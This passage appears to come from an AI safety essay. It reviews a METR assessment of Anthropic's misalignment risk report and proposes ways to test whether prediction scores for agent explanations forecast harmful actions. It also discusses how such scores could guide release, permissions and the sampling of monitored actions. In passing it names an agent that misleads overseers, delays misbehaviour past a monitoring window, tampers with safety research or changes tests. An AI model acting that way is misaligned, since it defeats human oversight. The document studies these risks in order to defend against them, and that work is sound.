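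Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

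The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, but there were no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same.

Limited capability had also been part of the case a year before, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4. This argument has the advantage of not requiring anyone to understand how a model makes decisions. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if its explanations are worthless. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and the case then has to rely more on evidence about how they behave. A prediction score could contribute to that evidence if the test covered the relevant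 threats, such as tampering with safety research, but a score for ordinary coding tasks would add very little.

### Testing whether a score predicts incidents

Mayne and colleagues scored the explanations of 18 models, but their test ended with the forecasts. It doesn't show whether models with higher scores went on to cause fewer incidents. A study could find out as follows:

1. Select at least 20 agents from several developers, each consisting of a particular model with particular tools.
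2. Before release, have the same predictors forecast whether each agent will cross certain limits in a shared set of cases. Give the scores and the definition of a harmful action to an outside body, so that nobody can change them later.
3. Measure each agent's success on its tasks and its rate of harmful actions in testing.
4. After release, log every tool call for six months. Have reviewers who don't know the prediction scores inspect the same share of each agent's logs.
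5. Compare the rates of harmful actions among agents with similar capabilities and permissions.

The reviewers need to inspect the same share of each agent's logs because a company that monitors closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The comparison could use this model:

log(expected harmful actions) = log(tool calls inspected) + a + b × prediction score + c × capability + d × harmful-action rate in testing

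The important number is b. If the prediction score is in units of ten percentage points, a b of −0.2 means that each additional ten points goes with 18% fewer harmful actions, holding capability and the harmful-action rate in testing constant. The model has to include capability because a more skilled agent may make fewer mistakes but also be given harder tasks. The harmful-action rate in testing is a baseline, like the forecast made without an explanation in a simulatability test. A company would know this rate anyway, so the prediction score is useful only if it adds information beyond it.

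Suppose well-predicted agents take one harmful action per 10,000 tool calls and poorly predicted ones take two. Reviewers would need to inspect about 235,000 calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the calls are independent. Getting enough agents is harder. Even millions of calls from one agent reveal little about whether prediction scores predict harm across agents, and 20 agents built on four models may count as closer to four independent agents than to 20.

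Companies may also withhold the agents that score worst, which would narrow the range of scores in the study. A pilot limited to low-stakes work could include those agents with less risk.

An experiment with two versions of one model would give clearer evidence about cause and effect. A developer could train one version to write more predictive reasoning, as Hase and Potts did, and randomly assign users to the two versions. The developer would check that both versions were equally capable, then count the harmful actions each attempted and completed. Fewer attempts by the trained version would mean that the training had improved the agent's behaviour. If both versions made the same number of attempts but the trained version completed fewer, overseers were probably making better use of its reasoning to intervene.

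Either study would mostly measure common harms. It couldn't show that a high score protects against a catastrophe that might happen once in millions of runs, or against an agent that waits longer than six months to act differently.

### Three ways to use a score

A company could treat a low score as a reason to withhold an agent, because a low score on harmful actions reveals a specific weakness in oversight, and a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a serious incident. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a similar rule for their own measures, under which an agent must reach minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from an isolated pilot to real use.

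Requiring predictability could rule out harmless agents if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, the chess engine would fail a test of whether people can predict its exact moves. The company should therefore test how well its engineers can predict harmful actions, and use the results to decide on particular permissions. If its engineers predict harm as poorly as overseer A, it could let the assistant propose edits for review but not run commands on live systems. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter requirements for agents that work without review. In their view, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent that works on its own.

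A high score is harder to justify as a reason to release an agent. If two agents cause equal harm in testing, it makes sense to prefer the more predictable one, because the company can plan around its failures. But to release it, the company also needs evidence that harm is rare, that the test resembles the real work, and that overseers act on their forecasts. Even when predictors usually do well, some explanations mislead all of them.

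If release depended on the score, developers would also have a reason to train for it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimize reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. A prediction score is more credible if outsiders choose the cases and predictors and the developer doesn't see them in advance.

The third use, deciding where to monitor, has the best case because a company can benefit from it without assuming that the agent is safe. For each kind of action, it can estimate the harm that its overseers won't see coming:

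unforeseen harm = number of actions × share that are harmful × share of those not foreseen × cost of each

The figures below are invented for the coding assistant, with the cost of a typical harmful edit set at 1.

| Action | Number per month | Harmful (%) | Harmful actions not foreseen (%) | Cost of each | Unforeseen harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing source code | 10,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
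| Changing tests | 500 | 2 | 80 | 1 | 8 |
| Deleting files | 200 | 1 | 75 | 20 | 30 |

Deletions are the first priority for review. Requiring approval for all 200 would address 30 units of unforeseen harm, or 0.15 per review, while reviewing all 10,000 source edits would address 5 units, or 0.0005 per review. A single prediction score for the assistant would hide this difference because most of the actions it covered would be source edits.

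Engineers may stop checking the kinds of actions they predict well, and an agent with a reason to mislead would have the most freedom there. The company should therefore check a random sample of those actions too. If the agent makes ten harmful source edits a month, a random check of 5% of all edits has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them within six months. If reviewers recognize only half of the harmful edits they see, it takes about a year to have the same chance of finding one.
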